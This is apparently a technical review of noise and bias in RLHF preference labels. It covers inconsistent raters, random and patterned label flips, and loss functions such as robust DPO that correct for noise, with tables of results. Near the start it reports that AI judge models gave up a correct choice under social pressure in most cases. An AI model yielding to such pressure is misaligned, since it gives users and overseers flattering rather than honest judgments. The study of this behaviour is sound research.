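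Social pressure worked much better than a false statement. In another condition, Wu told the models correctly what they had chosen but added that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This would produce systematic errors wherever the instructions to a judge reveal which answer someone hopes will win. (Wu's remaining experiments swapped labels in training data, which tests how reward models cope with errors, not how raters make them.)

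### Inconsistent raters and lenient verdicts

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot. In one dataset, a rater scored the same short exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

Such inconsistency does little harm if it averages out. The paper's evidence on this comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 American crowd workers each scored 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). The researcher who compared the requests judged that some differed only in wording.

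Rater inconsistency canceled out in one such pair but moved the average by about 15 points in another. The first pair was a question about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. About 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The second was a question about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. A similar share of raters, 24%, scored the versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The higher-scoring version mentions ignoring alarms, so some raters may have seen a real difference in danger.

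In the paper's most prominent result, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher on average, which suggests that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. If they had only added noise, their average scores should have matched everyone else's.

The 18.6% figure is probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The reported figure seems to come from adding the two counts, but filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only the 17 verdicts, or 11.3%.

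Small panels could account for some of these changes. If 60% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, most of a random panel of five will disagree 32% of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, so many verdicts could easily change with the choice of raters. Repeating the draws reduces the effect of chance, but the best comparison would be with random halves of the same raters.

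Small panels can't explain the 13-point gap, but the measure of inconsistency might. It compares how much each rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary within random groups of that rater's scores. It doesn't involve anyone scoring the same request twice. A rater who gives 90 to every question about self-harm therefore counts as more consistent than one who gives 90 to a request for methods but 20 to a question about avoiding the risks, even though the second rater may be reading more carefully. The gap could partly reflect whether people judge by topic or judge each request, and it could also reflect sincere differences in how permissive they are.

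### A proposal about strained raters

Working conditions could also bias many raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that also direct the user to sources of help. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this bias.

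They give a hypothetical example in which strain affects 20% of labels and makes the comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win on those labels. An answer that would otherwise win half its comparisons now wins 53%, which raises its Bradley–Terry score by 0.12 relative to the alternative. Training could magnify this effect. Under their formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, the odds of producing the comforting answer instead of the other would rise by a factor of 3.3 when β = 0.1.

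This is still a hypothesis, because the paper contains no measurements of preference raters. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and doesn't show an effect on preference labels. The most direct test would check whether raters favor comforting answers more as their exposure grows, but it requires records that AI companies and their contractors keep private. The proposed pilot study would instead look for comforting language in three versions of an open model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot couldn't show where such language came from, and that a company might have trained for warmth on purpose.

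### Disagreement about values

Some apparent errors may be real disagreements, which data cleaning should not remove. Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs in two datasets and concluded that most disputes reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. In one disputed pair, a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other lists some. Even more careful raters might disagree here, and training on the majority's choice would erase the minority's view.

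Zhang and colleagues propose training reward models on every vote and having them predict a range of scores for each answer. Their models were better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs from pairs that people agreed on.

Li and colleagues interpret the differences in their harm scores similarly. After seeing 100 of a person's scores, GPT-4.1 predicted the rest with an average error of about 20 points, compared with 25 when it saw group averages instead. Random differences would not be predictable like this, but the gain doesn't prove that the differences are about values, since a habit of using the top of the scale would also make someone's scores easier to predict. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when they let the traits interact, although most of the variation was between prompts, not people.

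Consistent labels don't necessarily reflect what a rater values. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading will give the same labels as one who sincerely wants more detail. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be consistent while judging different qualities. Clearer instructions would resolve that disagreement, but not one about disciplining pets.

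### How much of the error is systematic

These studies don't support a percentage, but they make it implausible that all human labels have the same flip rate. The reactor example suggests that wording can shift many people's judgments in the same direction, though it concerns harm scores rather than choices between two answers. The audits of preference labels did not test whether the mistakes favored any particular kind of answer.

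Having raters label the same pairs twice would help distinguish careless errors from a consistent bias. The careless team and the team that always picked the longer answer were both right 75% of the time. If they labeled everything again, the careless team would change 37.5% of its labels and the other team would change none. Real raters probably fall in between. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again, for example, their choices were less stable where they had first seen only a slight difference.

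Having raters label the same pairs twice is not enough to show how many of their errors are systematic. Suppose they are wrong 25% of the time and change 25% of their labels on the second pass. They might be guessing on half the pairs and getting the rest right, so that none of their errors are systematic. Or they might always be wrong on 10% of the pairs and mislabel the rest at random one time in six, so that two-fifths of their errors recur every time. More repeats would distinguish these cases, because labels on the guessed pairs would split about evenly, while labels on the pairs raters always get wrong would stay the same. Researchers would also need trustworthy answers for those pairs, and enough pairs to check whether the recurring errors favor length, flattery or anything else a model could learn.

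## Random flips injected into preference data

Nobody knows exactly which human preference labels are wrong. Researchers can get around this by reversing a known share of the labels in a dataset and comparing a model trained on the altered labels with one trained on the originals.

Most datasets already contain errors, so some of the added flips correct wrong labels. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels in a dataset where 25% are already wrong gives an error rate of 40%, not 55%.

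### Win rates as noise increases

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by treating a reward model's scores as correct. They trained this model, which had 11 billion parameters, on human preferences. They then used a policy with 770 million parameters to generate eight answers to each prompt, grouped the answers into four pairs, and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They corrupted these labels and trained the policy on them with DPO. They measured success by the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting model's. Both models came from Google's T5 family, and the tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue.

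The experiments used three types of noise. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise simulates a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model, with adjustable randomness. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each answer's score before comparing the two. Stochastic and Gaussian noise mostly mislabel close pairs, but all three types did about the same damage at the same overall error rate.

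Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained policy beat the starting model more than half the time at 45% noise, but not at 50%.

The steep drop near 50% fits the theory of random flips, which multiply the number of labels needed by about 6 at a flip rate of 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. A dataset of fixed size therefore soon becomes too small. Part of the drop may also arise because the same loss of quality lowers the win rate more when the contest is close than when the policy wins nearly every comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, taking 1 off the policy's score lowers a 95% win rate to 87%, but it lowers a 60% win rate to 36%.

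*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) found a more gradual decline on similar tasks. Across two models and two datasets, DPO's win rate against the starting model fell by 5.0 to 8.5 points when the flip rate rose from 0 to 20%. It fell by another 8.5 to 10.9 points when the flip rate rose from 20 to 40%, but every policy still won more than half its comparisons.

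Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the rate of noise matters, but not the type, holds only for the types they tried. None of their errors depended on length, flattery or any other feature of an answer, and the better answer was always at least as likely to be preferred as the worse one. They meant Gaussian noise to represent the mistakes of an imperfect reward model, but a real reward model's errors aren't random and independent for each answer. If it overrates one long-winded answer, it will probably overrate others like it.

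The best remedy differed among these three types of noise. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the pairs on which their reward model gave one answer at least an 80% chance of winning. This discarded more than half the data but improved the policy under stochastic and Gaussian noise, because most of the errors were in the close pairs. It didn't help against random noise, which is just as common among clear pairs. Gao and colleagues filtered with the correct scores, but a developer would have to estimate them.

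### Flips that follow a pattern

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared flipping preference labels at random with flipping them based on response length, so that the data favored shorter answers. They used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on each version of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. They then measured how often the model ranked test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

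| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length lowered accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as more labels were flipped by length, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but flipping by length gave lower accuracy than random flipping at all four rates.

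Errors that follow a pattern aren't always this harmful. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports simulations of a simple model that learns how much weight to give each feature of an answer. These weights define a direction, and the angle between the learned and true directions measures the model's error. The angle was about 9 degrees with clean labels and 22 degrees with random flips, averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%.

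Luo and colleagues also concentrated the flips on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to quality. When the features followed a symmetric bell curve, this was no worse than flipping at random. When their distribution was lopsided, the average angle rose to 34 degrees, and it reached 58 degrees at a flip rate of 40%. The losses designed to correct for noise did no better at that rate.

### How much random noise a dataset can absorb

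Even random flips do more harm on some datasets than on others. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) proved a result that helps explain why. In their setup, every example has the same two possible responses, A and B. A is better for some examples and B for the rest. The model represents each example as an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow.

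The proof assumes that the arrows form two clusters, one for each correct response, and that the clusters point in sufficiently different directions. It also assumes that labels flip independently at rate ε and that training stops after relatively few steps. Under these conditions, the model's error rate on new examples stays close to zero as long as

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

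where N is the number of labels, γ measures how tight the clusters are and C is a constant. The result covers DPO and several related losses.

The reason is similar to the one for simple voting. Early in training, each label pushes the boundary between A and B a little, and the average push roughly determines where the boundary ends up. Random flips shrink this average by the factor 1−2ε but don't change its direction. Sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, can tilt the boundary. If the clusters are tight and far apart, a slightly tilted boundary still passes between them.

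If C is 1 (its true value may differ), then with 10,000 labels and tight clusters (γ = 2), the guarantee holds up to a flip rate of about 44%. With loose clusters (γ = 1/8), it doesn't hold even without noise. With 100,000 labels, the guarantee would hold for the loose clusters up to a flip rate of about 32%.

Im and Li checked the prediction on sets of statements that either express or don't express a given AI behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two clusters were 18.3 units apart for willingness to make acausal trades (a kind of bargain between agents who can't communicate) and 5.1 units apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for acausal trades than for removing safety precautions. The clusters were farther apart in a version of Llama trained to follow instructions and closer together in a 3-billion-parameter version, and the models with greater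 separation were more robust to noise.

Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training to decide whether a dataset needs a loss that corrects for noise. They also expect the theorem to hold when the flip rate varies between examples, with the average rate in place of ε, but that can only be true if the rate is unrelated to the embeddings. The team that always picked the longer answer had an average error rate of only 25%, but errors like theirs would move the boundary.

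### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) as reward models on the helpful-harmless data after swapping up to half of the labels. Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

DeBERTa's average margin (the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's) halved when 16% of the labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at 33%. Accuracy fell much less. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points at 10% swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, it lost 17.4 points and did no better than chance.

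Random flips shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, so a smaller margin isn't damage in itself. Wu suggests that Gemma's margin lasted longer because larger models resist noise better. But if a model's scores exactly matched the frequencies in its labels, swapping a fraction ε of the labels would shrink each gap to at most 1−2ε of its original size, and the margin would halve by about 25% swaps at the latest. Gemma's margin had not halved by then, so its scores were probably too confident for such noisy labels.

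Swapping labels also made the scores correlate more strongly with answer length. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% and 20% of labels swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50% it fell to 0.15 because the scores had become nearly equal, but the rank correlation, which uses only their order, was 0.39. The rise from 0.16 to 0.39 in Wu's summary compares a Pearson correlation with a rank correlation.

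The rise up to 30% probably happens because simple cues take fewer labels to learn. Suppose a model needs 1,000 clean labels to learn that raters tend to prefer longer answers, and 100,000 to learn a subtle sign of quality. With 30% of labels flipped, it needs about six times as many for each. The dataset's 160,800 training pairs are then still plenty for learning the length preference, but no longer enough for the subtle sign.

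At 50% swaps, the labels contain no information about length either, so the model can't have learned from them that longer is better. The order of its scores must come from somewhere else, such as what the network learned before this training. Length is one of the most obvious ways texts differ, so even an arbitrary scoring rule is likely to sort them partly by length. Wu didn't test this explanation.

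*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) offers some support for this. The study trained a model to place texts that express the same preference close together, even when another text resembles them but takes the opposite side. Swapping half of the training examples made the labels uninformative, so the model still relied on what it had learned earlier. It scored 65.6% on ordinary test cases and 48.6% on hard ones, compared with 65.2% and 48.3% before this training.

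Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. The first result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that noise concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than other noise. Their noise never gave the worse answer in a pair more than a 50% chance of winning, whereas Wu introduced a systematic error by reversing the label on every close pair. The small effect of reversing the clearest pairs is more surprising. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, but the experiment doesn't show why.

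### Replacing a label at random

Some experiments replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them, so the percentage replaced is not the flip rate. If a label has two possible values, half of the random replacements match the original by chance. Replacing 40% of the labels therefore produces a flip rate of only 20%, and replacing all of them produces a flip rate of 50%.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced ratings with random ones on a seven-point scale, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". A random rating favors the wrong answer three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven. The table shows their replacement rates converted to flip rates, excluding ties. The scores are for a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, tested on RewardBench.

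| Ratings replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% |

Accuracy fell gradually and then collapsed, much as it did with flips. A model trained with three-quarters of its ratings replaced still did far better than chance. This is less surprising because only about a third of the remaining preferences were wrong.

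In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved ratings one step up or down at random. This barely changed the score, which was 84.6% even when every rating was moved. A one-step move can't reverse a preference, since "slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie. The test therefore shows only that the model tolerates imprecision about how much better an answer is. They call the shift systematic and conclude that their method absorbs systematic bias, but random moves don't test the effect of raters who consistently lean in one direction.

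### Which measurements show the damage

Moderate noise barely changes accuracy on ordinary test pairs. Luo and colleagues used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels flipped. A separate reward model compared its answers with those of a policy trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means no loss in quality. The table compares their results with those of two other studies.

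| Measurement | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: win rate against the policy trained on unflipped labels | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Luo and colleagues: accuracy on test pairs | 66.7% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*: accuracy on hard cases | 80.0% | 77.1% | – | 64.1% |
| *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*: accuracy on ordinary cases | 68.6% | 68.5% | – | 67.8% |
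| Wu: correlation of score with length | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

At 30% flips, the policy lost almost two-thirds of its comparisons, although its accuracy on test pairs had fallen by only 1.4 points. Accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, not by how much. Noise shrinks the differences in score, so the policy may change less during training and write answers closer to those it wrote before training. Consistent with this, a policy trained for one pass over the unflipped labels won 37.8% of its comparisons with the two-pass version, which is between the results for two passes with 20% and 30% flips.

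Flipping labels can raise accuracy while making the answers worse. When Luo and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data, raising the flip rate from 0 to 30% increased accuracy from 64.7 to 65.9% but lowered the win rate from 37.8 to 26.4%. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern in one variant of DPO and suggested that the noise kept the model from overfitting to weak preferences.

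Overall accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. Wu's DeBERTa model trained with 10% of labels swapped disagreed with the one trained on the original labels for about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may come from chance differences between training runs.

Label noise hurts performance more on hard cases. In the embedding study, swapping 30% of the labels erased about half of training's gain on hard cases and a quarter of its gain on ordinary ones. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of the ratings, accuracy fell by 9 points on RewardBench's difficult chat questions and 2 points on its safety questions.

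The least useful measurement is the corrupted reward model's own score. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then checked the choices with the model trained on the original labels. The model trained with 50% of its labels swapped chose no better than chance, but the scores it gave its choices kept rising as the number of answers grew, which is expected because adding candidates never lowers the highest score.

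Comparing a model with one trained on clean labels reveals the damage early, but a developer whose labels are all noisy can't make that comparison. Testing the model on a small set of hard pairs with trustworthy labels is more practical. Measuring the correlation between score and length is even easier, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it reflects a real preference for detail.

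## Loss functions that correct for label noise

Random label flips shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad answers. A developer who knows the flip rate can change the loss function so that training on noisy labels has, on average, the same effect as training on clean ones. Most such losses assume that every pair has the same flip rate, so they work better when raters are careless than when they are biased.

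### A ceiling on fitted scores

A plain Bradley–Terry fit reproduces the win rates in the recorded labels, flips included. Even an answer that every careful rater prefers wins only a share 1−ε of the recorded comparisons, so the fitted gap between two scores can't exceed

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.25 this ceiling is log 3, or about 1.1.

| Clean win rate | True score gap | Recorded win rate at ε = 0.25 | Fitted score gap |
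|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |
| 100% | no limit | 75% | 1.10 |

Noise shrinks the reward gap more for strong preferences than for weak ones. The true gap for a 99% preference is 2.4 larger than for a 90% preference, but after the flips it is only 0.22 larger. A developer could make up for the shrinkage by lowering β only if every gap shrank by the same factor, because the best policy depends only on the reward divided by β.

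*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* demonstrates the ceiling on a single pair of answers, one of which always won before any labels were flipped. A plain reward model's estimate of that answer's chance of winning settled near 80% when 20% of labels were flipped, and near 60% when 40% were.

### Conservative and robust DPO

Let Δ be the policy's implied score for the recorded winner minus its score for the recorded loser. DPO's loss on the pair is ℓ(w,l) = log(1+e^−Δ). Swapping the answers gives ℓ(l,w) = log(1+e^Δ), which is larger by Δ.

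Conservative DPO, which DPO's co-inventor Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two losses in proportion to the flip rate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w) = \ell(w,l) + \varepsilon\Delta$$

Robust DPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the second loss and rescales the result. It adapts the corrected loss that Natarajan and colleagues derived for classification:

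$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(w,l) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

In the simplified forms on the right, conservative DPO adds a penalty proportional to Δ, so training on a label stops widening the gap once it reaches log((1−ε)/ε). This limits overfitting to single labels but doesn't undo the shrinkage caused by flipped labels. At ε = 0.25, flips have already turned a 90% preference into 70%, and conservative DPO shrinks it further to 60%. Robust DPO instead subtracts a term proportional to Δ from the loss, which widens the gaps again.

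On average, the stretching is exactly right. Write a for the loss on the correct label and b for the loss on the flipped one. The training data contain the correct label with probability 1−ε and the flipped one with probability ε, so the expected robust loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)a - \varepsilon b\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)b - \varepsilon a\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,a = a$$

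The terms in b cancel, and (1−ε)² − ε² equals 1−2ε. The loss is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels. As an example, the policy might score the better answer in a pair 1 higher, with ε = 0.2.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
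| Robust DPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

Only robust DPO averages 0.313, the plain loss on a clean label. Conservative DPO ends up farther from it than plain DPO does.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the losses by training GPT-2 to write positive continuations of film reviews. A separate classifier rewarded each continuation for being positive, on a scale up to 1. With 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 after 1,000 steps, as high as DPO trained on clean labels. Plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The test suited the correction well because the classifier determined every clean label, and the researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal scores and knew the flip rate.

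### Variance and wrong guesses

Robust DPO gets the average right by making individual labels count for more, including the wrong ones. For a pair with score gap Δ, flips give the loss a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}\,|\Delta|$$

With a gap of 1, this is 0.67 at ε = 0.2, 2.4 at ε = 0.4 and 25 at ε = 0.49. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by 1−2ε keeps the variance bounded and gives the same best policy. But it also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the number of labels needed still grows with 1/(1−2ε)².

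Robust DPO has a less obvious drawback when each pair appears only once, as in most datasets. The loss on a single label falls without limit as Δ grows, whether or not the label is correct, so a model large enough to memorize its training pairs can keep lowering the loss by treating every recorded label as certain. Plain DPO's loss also falls as Δ grows, but its gradient with respect to Δ shrinks toward zero, while the size of robust DPO's gradient never drops below ε/(1−2ε), or 0.33 at ε = 0.2. In practice, training has to stop early to limit overfitting to wrong labels.

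Developers also rarely know the true flip rate ε. If they guess $\hat\varepsilon$ and the recorded win rate is q, robust DPO fits a clean win rate of $(q-\hat\varepsilon)/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$. The table gives examples for a true flip rate of 20%.

| Guessed flip rate | Fit to a true 60% preference | Fit to a true 90% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 56% | 74% |
| 10% | 57.5% | 80% |
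| 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 25% | 62% | 98% |
| 30% | 65% | no finite gap fits |
| 40% | 80% | no finite gap fits |

Underestimating the noise rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while overestimating it exaggerates preferences. If the estimate is high enough, the corrected win rate exceeds 100%, so the fitted gap between the two responses grows for as long as training continues.

Estimates of ε for real datasets differ widely. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and got the best results with 10%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software that flags suspicious labels and estimated 39% for the same data. The paper counts 321,600 examples, twice the number of training pairs, so it seems to have treated each answer as a separate example. An average answer can win one comparison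 and lose the next without any mistake by the raters, so the 39% probably doesn't measure how many labels are flipped.

### Losses that need no flip rate

Some losses avoid the guess. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) always equals the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1+e^Δ). Under random flips its expected value is

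$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon K$$

Label noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best model is the same for every flip rate below one half. Training therefore doesn't require knowing the rate.

However, the sigmoid loss discards the strength of a preference. Whether 51% or 99% of labels favor an answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough to improve the policy over its starting point, but it doesn't guarantee the best policy. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the usual logistic loss also ranks answers correctly under random flips. The sigmoid loss's practical advantage is that each label adds at most 1 to it, so a few labels that badly contradict the model can't dominate training. On a toy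 task in which the larger of two handwritten digits should win, the sigmoid loss ranked 68.8% of test pairs correctly after 40% of labels were flipped, compared with 58.3% for the logistic loss.

Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, gives less weight to labels that the policy contradicts. Each pair gets a weight proportional to

$$\sigma(\Delta)^{1/\beta'}$$

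where β′ sets how strict the filter is. At the default β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded label. Suppose one label has a log-probability of −0.1 and another has −1.0. With β′ = 1 their weights are about 1.4 and 0.6, and with β′ = 0.1 the second label drops out almost entirely.

Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs whose recorded labels the policy finds more probable. This differs from distributionally robust optimization, the source of its name, which usually trains against the worst plausible reweighting of the data. All pairs start with equal weight because the untrained policy gives every answer an implied score of zero. The weighting then reinforces whatever the policy learns first. This helps if early learning is mostly right, but it can suppress correct labels on unusual pairs.

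### Building flips into the model

Another approach leaves the loss alone and changes the predicted probability. If p is the clean probability of the recorded preference, the chance of seeing that label after possible flips is (1−ε)p + ε(1−p), and training minimizes

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside as biased because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses the same loss, apart from a constant. Both descriptions are defensible, because the 2026 paper uses "unbiased" to mean that the minimum is at the correct p with enough data.

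This loss and robust DPO treat suspicious labels very differently. Suppose the policy scores the recorded loser 5 higher than the recorded winner. At ε = 0.2, the gradient with respect to that gap has magnitude 0.99 under plain DPO, 1.33 under robust DPO and 0.02 under this loss. As with Dr. DPO, a label that the policy firmly contradicts has almost no effect.

The 2026 paper also proves that overestimating the flip rate does no harm if every clean preference is certain, because the right gap is then unlimited anyway. Without that assumption, its loss fits the same win rates as robust DPO. For example, a true 60% preference with 20% flips is fitted as 80% if the developer guesses a 40% flip rate.

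*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in a method called FA-DPO but gives each pair its own ε. A small logistic model predicts ε from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is, and their implied scores. Training alternates between this model and the policy. A pair's label has no effect if its estimated ε is 0.5, and above 0.5 training pushes the policy toward the opposite preference.

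### Results at 0, 20 and 40% flips

Three studies flipped labels at random in the helpful-harmless data. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* reports win rates against the starting model, and Nishimori and colleagues report win rates against a reference answer. Both studies trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Wu and colleagues measured how often Pythia-2.8B ranked test pairs correctly. Each cell gives the percentages with 0, 20 and 40% of labels flipped.

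| Loss | *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* | Nishimori and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 84.5 / 81.8 / 79.6 | 63.6 / 61.3 / 55.2 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 84.3 / 80.8 / 79.7 | 63.5 / 61.5 / 55.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 84.4 / 81.6 / 79.7 | 64.4 / 62.5 / 57.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | – | 66.2 / 64.2 / 58.8 |
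| Symmetric (sigmoid) | – | 85.8 / 84.4 / 82.1 | – |
| Unbiased (2026) | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | – | – |

Conservative DPO never differed from plain DPO by more than 1.1 points, so it offers little benefit here. Robust DPO's results are less consistent across studies. With 40% of labels flipped, it beat plain DPO by 14.6 points in one study and by 0.1 in another.

The way each study set ε may explain part of the difference. The 2026 study searched for the best settings for every loss, while Nishimori and colleagues gave robust DPO the exact share of labels they had flipped. That share leaves out errors already in the data, so the correction was probably too weak. This can't be the whole explanation, because a partial correction should still help. Plain DPO also lost only 4.9 points in their experiment, so robust DPO had less to recover.

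The authors' own method did best in each column, which is a reason to discount small differences between the newer losses. There is stronger evidence that some correction can help against heavy random noise, because Dr. DPO also did well in a study by competitors.

### When errors follow a pattern

Xu and colleagues also tested how well losses that assume a uniform flip rate handle non-uniform errors. They scored every pair with a randomly initialized formula based on the kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped the labels of those above a threshold. They then trained Pythia-1B on two datasets and measured accuracy on test pairs, again with 0, 20 and 40% of labels flipped.

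| Loss | UltraFeedback | HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.2 / 58.6 / 51.9 | 98.9 / 83.5 / 58.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 / 59.0 / 53.9 | 99.2 / 82.5 / 60.9 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 / 61.7 / 47.7 | 96.8 / 87.8 / 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 / 69.8 / 70.8 | 99.6 / 98.1 / 98.8 |

Robust DPO helped a little at 20% flips and was worse than plain DPO at 40%. The theory would predict this, because these flips reversed every label on some pairs and none on others, and no single flip rate ε describes that. Luo and colleagues found a similar result at 40% when they simulated patterned flips.

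The label errors barely hurt FA-DPO, but the test favored it because the errors came from the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses. However, the version tested could use only the length features. These include the average length of the two answers and the size of the length difference, but they don't record which answer won. FA-DPO can therefore learn that raters err more often on long answers or on pairs of unequal length, but it can't represent a rater who errs toward the longer answer.

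Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk or run from comparisons between short recordings of movement. They corrupted the labels in eight patterned ways, such as flipping the labels on pairs of similar recordings or on pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. The main training method was RIME, which filters out or reverses labels that conflict with its reward model's predictions.

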